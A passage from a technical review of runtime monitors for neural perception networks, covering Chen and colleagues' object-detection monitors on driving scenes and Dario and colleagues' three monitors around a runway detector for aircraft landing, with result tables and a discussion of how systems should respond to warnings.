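Chen and colleagues first inserted 376 errors into correct KITTI labels, and the monitors found 363 of them with 23 false alarms. They then ran the monitors on a real Faster R-CNN in five driving scenes and checked each warning by hand. The table shows the totals for the five scenes.

| Warning | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual location | 4 | 0 | 100% |
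| Unusual size | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Lost object | 486 | 79 | 86% |
| Changed label | 153 | 14 | 92% |

Nearly three quarters of the warnings concerned lost objects, which an activation monitor on detections cannot report. Overall, 87% of the warnings were correct, slightly more than the 84% given in the paper. Since the researchers checked only the warnings, these figures don't show how many of the detector's errors the monitors missed.

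The average monitoring time per scene ranged from 39 to 72 milliseconds, but the slowest case took 155, mostly because of tracking. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler tracker or a time limit after which the monitor skips to the next frame. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the work in a journal version, *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, using several public datasets and open-source detectors. They report that the monitors found most of the spatial and temporal errors.

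### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In their April 2026 landing study, Dario and colleagues put their three monitors in series around the runway network, a small version of the fast detector YOLOv5. The network's training images were synthetic, generated with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 64% of the 12,212 available images that lay within the intended flight conditions, a cone of positions and angles leading to the runway. They split these by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar for a fair test. They then tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

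Each image first goes through the flight-conditions monitor, which uses this cone, and then through the image-property monitor. The box monitor runs last, after the network has looked for the runway, and its boxes are built only from correct training detections. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or placed it too inaccurately.

The table gives the results on the unaltered test images. The first two columns are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

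| Monitor | Errors stopped | Right predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The box monitor alone accounted for most of the small drop in the error rate among accepted images. Some of the flight-conditions monitor's rejections of images that the network gets right are intended, since the monitor is meant to reject images taken outside the cone.

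Even when the researchers added only the lightest noise to the images, the image-property monitor rejected nearly all of them, although the network was still right on 68%.

Outside the laboratory, the flight-conditions monitor needs the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver or similar sensor, even though the vision system is meant to compute that position from images of the runway. If that sensor fails, the monitor fails too. The study also could not check whether the weather and lighting matched the intended conditions, because the dataset doesn't record them.

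### After a warning

None of these papers tests a complete response to a warning. The Audi network is a standby, so the car can stop using it after a warning while the main system continues to drive. If the main system has already failed, the car needs another fallback, such as slowing down and stopping.

In the object-detection papers, the system discards a detection when the monitor raises a warning, which is risky if the object is real. Chen and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detected in a part of the image where none appeared in the training data. The detection may be false, but it may also be a real pedestrian in an unusual place, whom the car must not ignore. A safer response would be to keep the object's position and treat its class as unknown.

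Dario and colleagues judge each landing image separately. In an actual approach, a single rejection would matter little because the aircraft could use the next accepted image. But consecutive images look alike, so rejections probably come in long runs, and the aircraft would then have to rely on other sensors or abort the landing.

The evidence comes from recorded road scenes, synthetic landings and the laboratory track where Cheng tested his robust monitor. None of these studies reports how often a monitor warned in a vehicle in regular service, or whether its warnings prevented an accident. Recorded data can show how often a monitor would have warned, but not how a driver or control system would have reacted.
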